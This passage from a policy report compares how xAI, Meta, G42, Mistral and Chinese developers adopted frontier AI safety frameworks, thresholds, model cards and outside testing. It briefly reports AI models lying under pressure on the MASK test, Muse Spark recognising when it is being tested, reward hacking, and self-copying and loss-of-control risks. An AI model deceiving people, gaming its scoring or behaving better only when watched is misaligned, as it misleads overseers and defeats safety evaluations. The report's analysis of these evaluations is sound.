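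The answer matters more for Ergo than for most models. On Amazon's own software tasks, Ergo solved 65.4%, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5 and 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity and released it behind safeguards that OpenAI controls. Writing software and attacking it are different skills, and Amazon's critical threshold may be higher than OpenAI's High. But the skills overlap enough that Amazon should be able to explain why a model that programs better than GPT-5.5 is safe to give away.

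Open weights also make testing before release unusually important. A company can add a filter to a hosted model or withdraw it after finding a problem, but Amazon can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals. A convincing evaluation would therefore include tests of a version of Ergo deliberately retrained in this way, and would report whether the model reaches each of the three thresholds.

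Ergo comes from a different group within Amazon, Frontier Model Research. If that group published the same kind of evaluation as the Nova team, that would be good evidence that the whole company had adopted the practice. Otherwise, the practice might be limited mainly to the Nova team.

### What outsiders cannot check

Even if a company published all its evaluations, outsiders would still have to trust what it reported. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Although protecting model weights is central to most frameworks, the institute doesn't compare companies on it because they rarely disclose enough.

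Outside testing only partly solves this, because a tester such as Apollo examines the model rather than the company's work. An auditor would check whether staff ran the tests properly, whether they reported every important result and whether the results support the decision to release. None of the nine companies had commissioned an independent review of that kind for its flagship model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise points to the lack of standard audits. Without a standard, "we tested the model for biological risk" can describe months of work with specialists at one company and a short set of multiple-choice questions at another. Financial auditors follow agreed rules about which records they may see and what they must report, while AI testers negotiate these terms with each developer.

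The terms of outside testing often favour the developer. Outsiders need OpenAI's approval to publish what they find when testing its models before release. OpenAI also has the final say over what appears in its system card, as Google DeepMind does over its model cards. Both companies pay some of their testers but say that payment never depends on the findings. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, but it makes the public more likely to hear about reassuring results than disputed ones.

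Companies' descriptions of their own progress are hard to interpret. Anthropic and Meta said their frameworks were substantially implemented, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said theirs were still in progress. Yet reviewers gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind better grades than Meta for both their frameworks and their testing. Meta may have carried out its promises faster, promised less, or judged itself more generously. An auditor with access to all four companies could find out which.

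## Four companies over time: xAI, Meta, G42 and Mistral

xAI, Meta, G42 and Mistral all signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so they faced the same pledge and the same deadline. They then behaved so differently that the pledge alone can't explain what each one did.

| Company | First framework | Safety tests published under it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | By November 2025 | Rewrote its framework without numerical limits |
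| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 | Tests its Muse Spark models against set thresholds |
| G42 | February 2025 | Unconfirmed | Has promised annual outside audits |
| Mistral | None | None by June 2026 | Has no public framework |

### xAI's disappearing limits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the deadline with a draft. On 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, xAI (2025) released a risk management framework and promised an updated version within three months. It took six.

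In a copy of the draft from 20 February, xAI (2025) listed six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, each with a possible limit on its model Grok's score. One was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and xAI gave 15% as an example of a limit for Grok. It wrote each of the six limits as "X%" followed by an example, and put off choosing the real numbers.

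The example limits were so strict that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had already exceeded two of them. They make most sense as limits on Grok's scores with its safeguards switched on, since xAI wrote that safeguards would be adequate only if scores stayed within the limits.

xAI's final *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) kept five of the six tests but set no limit on any of them. It relied instead on xAI's one-in-20 limit for answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, and on a requirement that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK. That test pressures a model to lie and compares its answers with those it gives when asked neutrally.

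This explains why *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study, reports that xAI removed the draft's specific capability thresholds, while METR still counted xAI among the companies with thresholds in December 2025. xAI did remove the six limits, although it had only ever offered them as examples. The final text did contain numerical thresholds, but they applied to how often Grok refused or lied.

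SaferAI found other commitments that had weakened between the draft and the final version. In the draft, xAI promised that internal and "qualified external red teams" would attack Grok's safeguards. In the final version, it dropped the promise of outside testing and wrote only that it "may" show outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat with a statement that it may do so if it considers this warranted.

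Losing the red-team promise matters more because xAI's limit on biology and chemistry depends on refusals that attackers may get around.

xAI also widened an exception. Both versions let trusted users get answers that Grok would refuse to give other people. The draft's example of such a user was a safety auditor, and in August xAI added "large enterprise customers under contract".

The final version was stronger than the draft in some ways that SaferAI's comparison leaves out. The draft covered only models that xAI had not yet begun developing, whereas the final version applied to its models generally. The final version also described filters that block help with five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, which xAI had identified with specialists at organisations such as SecureBio and RAND. The draft mentioned filters only as one of several safeguards that xAI might use.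 xAI gave no public reasons for its changes, so outsiders can't tell which ones came from experience and which made the rules easier to meet.

The next two versions followed the law closely. In December 2025, two days before California's law took effect, xAI renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) and declared that it complied with the law. xAI replaced its own figure of 100 deaths with the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured. It also cited the Frontier Model Forum's red-teaming protocols as an example of good practice, which is direct evidence that the Forum's work reached a company outside it. The two numerical limits stayed the same.

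In June 2026, xAI rewrote the framework using the terms of the European Union's code of practice (xAI, 2026). The new text has no numerical limits and no longer mentions the Forum.

| Subject | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on scores in tests of dangerous ability | Six examples | None | None | None |
| Share of restricted biology and chemistry questions answered | No limit | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | No number |
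| Dishonesty on MASK | Example: under 50% | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | No number |
| Outside teams to attack safeguards | Promised | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| Rules named in the text | None | None | California's law | EU code |

The June version also adds harmful manipulation as a risk and requires a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI commits to continue developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. METR had found no condition for halting development in xAI's earlier text, so the company added one element of the originators' policies but dropped its own numbers. xAI refers to "risk tiers" for each danger without describing them, though regulators may have seen the details.

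### xAI's model cards

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025), a reporter at Fortune, wrote that the company claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details. SaferAI considers this a breach of the commitment xAI made in its framework to share test results.

xAI's own documents make the breach less clear. The draft was the only version in existence when Grok 4 came out, and it covered only models "not currently in development". In a disclosure attached to its December 2025 framework, xAI dated the start of Grok 4's training to about September 2024, five months before the draft. It had also written only that it "may" publish test results.

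The draft therefore seems not to have covered Grok 4, but this does little to excuse xAI. The company had met the Seoul deadline with a document that did not apply to the model it was building at the time. The Seoul commitments had no such exception, and by signing them xAI had affirmed the practice of reporting publicly on its models' capabilities.

xAI has published cards for later models, and its *Trust & Safety* page now promises one for every frontier model. They have not always arrived on time. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), by which time the company was trading as SpaceXAI. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that it had no model card at launch. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed on 14 July.

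The next card, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), was published promptly. It is dated 12 August, the same day the model went on sale in the European Union, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Safety tests take up only about a quarter of its 41 pages. SpaceXAI describes the card's main purpose as showing where the model is most useful.

The card reports that Grok 4.6 scored below the safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge in the June 2026 framework. Since that framework contains no numbers, a reader can't check the claim. Its scores are far above the examples in the February 2025 draft:

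| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 67.4% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 65% | 90.0% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cybersecurity knowledge) | 50% | 90.1% |

These results don't prove that Grok 4.6 would have failed the draft's rules. SpaceXAI ran the biology tests without the safeguards it applies for ordinary users, but the draft's limits probably applied to a model with them. The format of the virology test may also have changed. Still, if 67.4% is below a threshold, SpaceXAI should be able to publish that threshold.

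With its safeguards on, Grok 4.6 did well in SpaceXAI's tests. It refused every dangerous request in the company's biology and chemistry tests. On an internal hacking test, it complied with 6.9% of harmful or borderline requests, compared with 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On StrongREJECT, a public test of resistance to jailbreaks, it complied with 3.9% of requests, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5.

Some outside testing has also resumed. SpaceXAI gave an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 to outside evaluators, whom it did not name, and reported that they confirmed its own findings on cyberattacks. Scale AI tested Grok 4.6's refusals on nuclear and radiological questions.

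SpaceXAI also seems to have stopped treating its limit on dishonesty as binding. In both 2025 frameworks, meeting the limit was a condition for releasing a model. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI describes the same kind of score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Grok 4.5 was dishonest in only 0.67% of cases under a revised scoring method, so the change did not affect its release, but it could affect the release of a later model with a worse score.

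xAI now tests its models and publishes the results, so its adoption is no longer purely nominal. But outsiders can't tell which result would make it hold a model back.

### Meta's Muse Spark models

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. Version 1.1 covered only forthcoming models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, in line with the Seoul commitments. SaferAI noted that a model would meet the framework's threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company. A model that made an existing danger somewhat worse would not have met it.

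For more than a year, Meta had a framework with all nine of METR's elements but published little testing. Meta may have believed its models were not advanced enough to need more, which the framework's scope would have allowed.

That changed on 8 April 2026 with Muse Spark, the first model from a rebuilt development programme. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that the new methods could match the performance of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power. On the same day, Meta announced its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling it "significantly updated and more rigorous". The framework covers chemical and biological risks and cyberattacks, and adds loss of control.

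Meta has since published at least three safety reports under this framework. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the evidence behind Meta's decision to launch and its conclusion that the remaining risk was acceptable for use within its assistant, Meta AI. A second report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, covers a version that has several AI agents work on a problem together. Although that version builds on Muse Spark, Meta tested it in all three areas instead of relying on the earlier results, and concluded that the extra reasoning had not raised its risk level.

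The third report is the most informative. On 9 July 2026 Meta (2026) announced that, before safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the company's "high risk" threshold for every risk except loss of control, which remained at "moderate or lower". Meta added several layers of safeguards, tested them, judged that they had brought every risk down to "moderate or lower", and released the model.

This is better evidence than the original launch in April. Meta published the framework, the test results and the model together then, so it could have written the rules after seeing the results. By July the framework had been public for three months, so outsiders knew the rule before they saw the result.

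Meta had outsiders test the first Muse Spark before release. It also used PropensityBench, a test from researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Using an outsider's test is a weaker check than having an outsider run it, because Meta still chooses the settings and interprets the results.

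Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark often recognised when its alignment was being tested, according to *Meta Launches Muse Spark*, a summary of the launch by the marketing company Social9. This makes the other findings harder to interpret, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The problem mainly affects tests of loss of control, the area in which Meta gave its models their most reassuring result. It matters less for biology, where the main question is what the model can do.

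Critics have also objected to how Meta governs the process. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) points out that Meta itself decides which risks are "within acceptable levels", though the same is true of the originators. The Future of Life Institute urged Meta to make its thresholds measurable and set up audits of its framework, and criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Like the originators, Meta has weakened its commitment to pause.

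Even so, Meta is the best-documented case of substantive adoption by a later adopter. Amazon has also published tests under its framework, but Meta has reported that a model crossed a threshold, which safeguards it then added and its decision to release the model. There is no evidence of the framework making Meta give up something it wanted. In all three reports, Meta concluded that the risk was acceptable, and adding safeguards is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a launch.

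In October 2026 Meta revised the framework again and gave version 2.1 a different title. It also launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, that month. If Meta had raised a threshold just as a stronger model approached it, the case for substantive adoption would be weaker.

### G42 and the promise of an audit

G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, published its framework in February 2025 with help from SaferAI. SaferAI later ranked it third of twelve and disclosed that it had helped G42.

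The score deserves some weight because SaferAI published quotations and reasons for each of its judgements, which readers can check. But the criteria came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the SaferAI study, so G42 had advice from the people who set the criteria it was scored on.

G42 owes its high rank mainly to governance, where only Anthropic scored higher. It came sixth in identifying risks. Its framework creates a board of two executives responsible for AI, the head of technology risk, and the general counsel. Staff must report the results of capability tests to this board and to senior executives at least every six months. G42 also promises to let employees report breaches anonymously and to give the Emirati government detailed information. An adviser can bring arrangements like these from banking or aviation and write them into a policy fairly quickly, but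 building the tests that the board is supposed to review takes much longer.

The most unusual promise is "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework". SaferAI gave this promise 90%, the highest score of any company for external audits.

How much a review can reveal depends on its scope. Anthropic, which scored 75%, promised a review roughly once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might confirm that staff ran a biological test on schedule and sent the results to the right people, without assessing whether the test was any good. G42's wording also concerns compliance, though the company separately promises to seek expert advice on its tests and safeguards.

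xAI's version of an audit is weaker still. In its December 2025 framework, xAI gave the job of auditing to its "risk owners", the people already responsible for reducing each risk, so they would be checking their own work. Nor did any of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

G42's first annual audit should have taken place by February 2026, but whether it did is unconfirmed. G42 promised only to hold audits, so it could have kept the promise without publishing anything. SaferAI's grade covers only the text, and the Future of Life Institute's index leaves G42 out, so neither shows whether the audit took place.

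Even a short public statement naming the auditor, the period covered and any breaches found would put G42 ahead of most larger developers. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether G42 uses its framework.

### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral, a French developer that releases many of its models for anyone to download, signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute ranked Mistral last in its index and called this "European dissonance", because the European Union leads in regulating AI safety while its leading developer does so badly.

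The institute also reported that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the most extreme risks and have no stated strategy for controlling very advanced AI. In an interview in April 2024, before the Seoul summit, chief executive Arthur Mensch said he did not believe in artificial general intelligence and likened talk of it to religion.

Declining to publish a safety framework can be reasonable. If Mensch is right, a framework of thresholds for catastrophic abilities would take effort to write and prevent little harm. A company that publishes nothing also avoids the false reassurance that a document like xAI's first draft could give.

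But this doesn't explain why Mistral signed. Companies that disagreed with the pledge could stay out of it, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did. Signing also didn't oblige Mistral to adopt the originators' list of dangers. Cohere published a framework that left several of them out. Mensch's doubts also don't apply equally to every risk in the pledge. A model can help with cyberattacks without being artificial general intelligence, and companies can already test for that ability.

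Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice in 2025, so it may have shown regulators an unpublished safety framework. But the code requires a framework only from companies whose models are powerful enough to fall under its safety chapter.

In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, its largest model. A report on the model's dangerous abilities would be the first sign that Mistral had adopted the originators' testing but not their framework.

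### What moved each company

Concern for reputation best explains why xAI, Meta and G42 published when they did. All three released their first frameworks in the month of the Paris summit, when no law yet required them to. xAI published an unfinished draft, which suggests that it cared more about having something to show than about having working rules. Reputation was not enough to persuade Mistral, which faced little more than criticism for missing the deadline.

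After that, law seems to have influenced xAI's documents most. Two successive versions took their terms from rules that were about to apply or had recently taken effect. Criticism may also have mattered, since xAI finished its overdue framework about a month after Nolan's report on Grok 4. But the European Union's obligations for general-purpose models also began that August, so the timing fits either cause.

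Law explains less about why Meta went further than xAI, since California's law covers both companies, yet Meta reported much more about its tests and how the results affected a release. Growing capability better explains the timing, because Meta published its new framework and its first detailed safety report alongside the model that returned it to the frontier. But capability can't be the whole explanation, since xAI was also building models close to the frontier and disclosed less.

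Staff may account for part of the difference. Meta's preparedness, red-teaming, alignment and security teams wrote its July report. The report's contact is Nathaniel Li, lead author of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge that xAI also uses. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of professionals carrying practices from one organisation to another. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. However, a company's leaders decide whether to hire such people, so their presence may partly reflect a commitment that already existed.

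G42 got outside expertise from SaferAI. It also had a commercial reason to look trustworthy, because Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. The deal included assurances to the American and Emirati governments about the safe use of AI. Pressure from Microsoft is therefore plausible, but nothing in G42's framework shows a link to the investment.

The evidence for pressure from customers is weaker. xAI now sells Grok mainly as a tool for coding and office work, and businesses may want a detailed model card before they buy. The cards mostly describe what the model can do, which suggests that buyers ask more about performance than safety. xAI's August 2025 framework mentions large customers as users who might be allowed to bypass the safeguards.

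## Developers in China

No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but Chinese developers can read the Forum's guidance and the leading developers' safety frameworks, and they compete with those developers. If Chinese developers have adopted the same practices, the practices can spread without Forum membership.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed there. MiniMax and 01.AI signed in 2025. None of these three companies had published a safety framework by September 2026. The Future of Life Institute had found none by June of that year from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, neither of which signed the commitments. No framework from any of the five companies has come to light since.

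### The Chinese industry pledge

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, and all three Chinese companies that have signed the Seoul commitments. The alliance is an industry group that takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within that ministry, announced the pledge.

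Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found similar promises and sometimes identical language in the two pledges, and concluded that the Seoul pledge had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The table compares the Chinese text with the Seoul text archived by AGORA.

| Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Manage risks throughout development and deployment; red-team models before release or update | Kept |
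| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and give examples | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" | Much weaker |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds; secure unreleased weights | Outline how to find and reduce risks; secure data, software and hardware | Partly kept, with no mention of weights |
| IV. Set out what happens if a model crosses a threshold, and if necessary don't develop or deploy it | Nothing | Left out |
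| V. Keep investing in better assessments and safeguards | Advance safety research and keep improving | Kept in general terms |
| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialist teams | Kept, and more specific |
| VII. Tell the public how the company is carrying out the commitments, and give governments more detail | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Mostly kept, with no mention of governments |
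| VIII. Explain how outsiders help to assess risks | Accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" | Left out, apart from this phrase |
| Publish a safety framework before the next summit | Nothing | Left out |

The Chinese pledge keeps much of the management structure but omits the if-then rules. Its "baselines" are a weak substitute for those rules, because the Chinese phrase means baselines that fit actual needs, and a signatory doesn't have to publish its baseline, justify it or take any particular action when a model fails it.

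The wording of the Chinese commitments is closest to the Seoul text in its introduction, which lists practices that developers already considered good. Seoul signatories affirmed that they would report their models' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and Chinese signatories promise clear information about a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". However, the Seoul list overlaps heavily with the White House commitments of 2023, so the Chinese drafters could have borrowed from either.

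The purpose of red-teaming also changed as the practice spread. The Seoul text calls for red-teaming to find "severe and novel threats". The Chinese pledge gives priority to testing how well large models understand, reason and make decisions, and how they perform in fields such as education, healthcare and law. Singer overstates the similarity by describing both pledges as promising red-teaming for severe threats.

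The Chinese text goes further than the Seoul text on some subjects. Signatories promise to detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and run regular simulated attacks on their own infrastructure. They also promise "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects, a subject the Seoul text omits. That clause matters in China, where several leading developers let anyone download their models' weights.

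Singer suggests that red lines could have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. But some later adopters outside China also left out any condition for halting development, although they had signed a pledge that called for one.

In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a government-backed network of research institutions, published a revised pledge, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds promises to cooperate internationally and to prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", but it still has no thresholds for stopping. It also drops the first version's reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, so the pledge is now stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control.

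*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that five companies that had not signed the first pledge signed the revised one. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) noted in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek did not sign the revised pledge. A reader commented beneath their article that the second round was only a work plan, and that DeepSeek and others had already disclosed how they were carrying out the first pledge. The five new signatures are evidence against the claim that the second round was only a work plan. The claim about disclosure is plausible, because CAICT said it would follow up with signatories through disclosure and testing. The Seoul commitments have no such follow-up.

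### The Shanghai framework

Also in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a model for developers to adopt. The framework includes the if-then rules that the pledge omits.

The framework sets two kinds of threshold for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protections and oversight before going further. A "red line" marks unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead the developer to restrict further development or public release. A model crosses one of the biological red lines if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework pairs this red line with two existing tests, including WMDP-Bio, which xAI also uses.

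Before training, the developer should predict the new model's abilities from scaling laws, the statistical relationships between a model's size or computing power and its performance. It should then test the model before release and monitor it afterwards. The whole procedure resembles those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published the framework with an analysis that applied it to Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues point out that Chinese researchers had previously done little work on strategic deception by AI systems or on the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. This is good evidence that testing methods spread from Britain to China, probably because the institute had made the software easy for others to use.

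No company is publicly known to have adopted the framework, though one could be using it privately. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes it only as an example for developers. The idea of thresholds has reached Chinese researchers, but there is no sign that it governs commercial releases.

Concordia AI has continued to test models from outside the companies that develop them. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models Concordia monitored, while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Publishing results like these can embarrass a developer, but Concordia cannot delay a release.

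### What the companies did

The absence of frameworks doesn't mean that these companies did nothing about safety. The table shows where six of them stood in late 2026.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Chinese pledge, December 2024 | Published framework | Notable recent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed | Signed | None known | Released GLM-5.3 in stages |
| MiniMax | Signed | Signed | None known | Described its approach to safety in stock-market listing documents |
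| 01.AI | Signed | Signed | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Signed | None known | Worked on reducing reward hacking |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | Signed | None known | Disclosed how prone its models are to misalignment |
| Moonshot | Did not sign | Did not sign | None known | Removed cyberattack material from training |

DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, two of the dangers in the originators' frameworks. It has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell what it found, how hard it tried to bring out the models' abilities, or whether the tests influenced a release. In October 2026 Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits flaws in how its work is scored. These methods are useful for safety, but they don't show whether a model could help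 someone build a weapon.

Alibaba has been more open about its Qwen models' behaviour than about their dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute credited it with disclosing more than its peers about misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. Alibaba also divides safety work between the team that builds Qwen and the company's security team, so one may catch a problem the other misses. But it hasn't published biological or cyber tests of the models, and neither its disclosures about misalignment nor this division of work replaces them.

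Z.ai has some procedures for responding to incidents and for reducing risks when its own staff use new models, according to the same index. Its staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026 resembles the originators' cautious launches, but companies also release products in stages for commercial reasons. The staged release would be a safety practice if Z.ai used test results to decide when to begin the next stage.

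*AI Safety in China* reported in February 2026 that the listing documents from Z.ai and MiniMax, a newer source of information, showed how the two companies describe safety to investors. Companies have reason to be careful about what they tell investors, but these documents are meant to explain business risks, so they may include little about a catastrophe that would mainly harm other people.

### Moonshot and Kimi K3.1 Pro

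Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, provides the best evidence of a Chinese developer changing a model for safety reasons. Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (23 October 2026) that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

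The reduction was small compared with the model's progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro still gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor, which had scored 33%. It would have gained 57.5 without the removal, so the removal cut the improvement by about a sixth. The model Moonshot released can still do about four in five of the tasks on the test.

Even so, Moonshot's decision to limit what its model knows was sensible, because restoring missing knowledge to a downloadable model is harder than removing refusals. A skilled user with the right data could still teach the model some of that knowledge. The most important thing to know about the safeguard is how much effort this would take, which can't be measured by testing only the unmodified model.

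The removal probably had a commercial cost too. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers have promoted open models partly because security teams can adapt them for defence. Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so a model that is worse at hacking is less useful to security teams.

Moonshot had no framework, but its practice was substantive for one danger. It measured a dangerous ability, changed what it released and disclosed both scores. SpaceXAI, by contrast, had a framework but did not publish the thresholds for Grok 4.6. Moonshot set no rule in advance and didn't say what score would have been too high, so it could have accepted 81% simply because that was the final score.

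Little evidence suggests that Moonshot took the idea of curbing its new Kimi model's hacking ability from the developers that originated such practices. It had signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the first Chinese pledge, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision with growing fears that autonomous AI could make hacking much worse. Anthropic's Mythos contributed to those fears, so Anthropic may have influenced Moonshot by showing the danger, without Moonshot copying its policy.

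Pressure from Beijing may also have influenced Moonshot's decision. In July 2026 Chinese officials met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, possibly including those with open weights, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). A developer that wanted to keep releasing its weights therefore had a reason to show restraint. The timing fits, but no public evidence links the meetings to the decision.

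### Behind, or answering to the state

Chinese developers appear to be behind in adopting frontier safety practices. A Concordia survey found that only three of thirteen had published risk evaluation results. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also cites a review of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents, which found that Chinese laboratories acknowledged testing for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted it. The Future of Life Institute criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving extreme risks to the government, a strategy it called "complete passivity".

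These companies once had a partial excuse because their models were weaker and the Seoul commitments cover only frontier AI. The excuse still partly applied to Moonshot in July 2026. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 32.2% for hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The excuse applied much less to Z.ai, because RANE described its GLM 5.2 that same month as almost as good at finding software flaws as Mythos, the model Anthropic had held back.

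The other reading is that Chinese companies answer to the state, and that scorecards based on voluntary policies leave out much of what they do. Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies offering generative AI to the public to register models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so a company that ignores them faces criticism rather than legal penalties.

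A national standard from April 2025 supports those assessments with tests for 31 kinds of risk, including numerical pass marks. Chinese developers therefore already work with thresholds set outside the company, which few of the Western frameworks have. But the 31 risks concern illegal or politically sensitive content, discrimination, unfair business practices, individual rights and unreliable service. A model could pass without anyone checking whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls the regulator's standards "worlds away" from what people at Anthropic mean by AI safety.

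State guidance comes closer to the leading developers' concerns. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework each year since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that version 2.0 covered open-source models and catastrophic risks in more depth than the first version. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, and companies helped draft it.

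TC260 warns in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. The committee also points to signs that AI systems are beginning to improve themselves, and asks whether their development could outrun human control. The document contains safety guidelines for developing models, principles for grading risks and a separate framework for AI agents. It also calls promoting innovation the first priority, which may explain why it takes the form of guidance.

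Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes these yearly updates as the regulator's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding law. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 mentions AI risks but, according to *AI Safety in China*, creates no new binding duties for developers. Not all officials and their advisers treat extreme risks as urgent. *AI Safety in China* reported that one major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

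Guidance can still matter more in China than its legal status suggests. Singer notes that the industry alliance's recommendations and pledge from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so companies may expect today's guidance to become law. Regulators can also act quickly when they see a problem. After an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Their stated concern was data security, where risks are easier to recognise than a model's hidden capabilities in biology.

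The claim that Western scorecards undercount Chinese developers' safety practices is partly right, because the Future of Life Institute can't give credit for tests that a company shows only to regulators. But the institute did count regulation, and reported that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected it. Their scores would presumably have been lower otherwise.

The best evidence for the second reading is the testing by CAICT, a state-backed body. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's July 2025 assessment of fifteen models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. The originators' thresholds cover a similar risk, but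 the three companies had published no such tests themselves. In February 2026 CAICT added further frontier risks to its standard tests, according to *AI Safety in China*.

The Chinese companies' silence doesn't prove that nobody tests their models, since CAICT has assessed some of them. But these assessments don't show that the companies have caught up, because they covered misuse in coding and left out biological weapons. CAICT also published most of the results without naming the models, so the public doesn't know which company made the two high-risk ones or whether it changed them afterwards.

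## Whether laws explain the spread better than industry example

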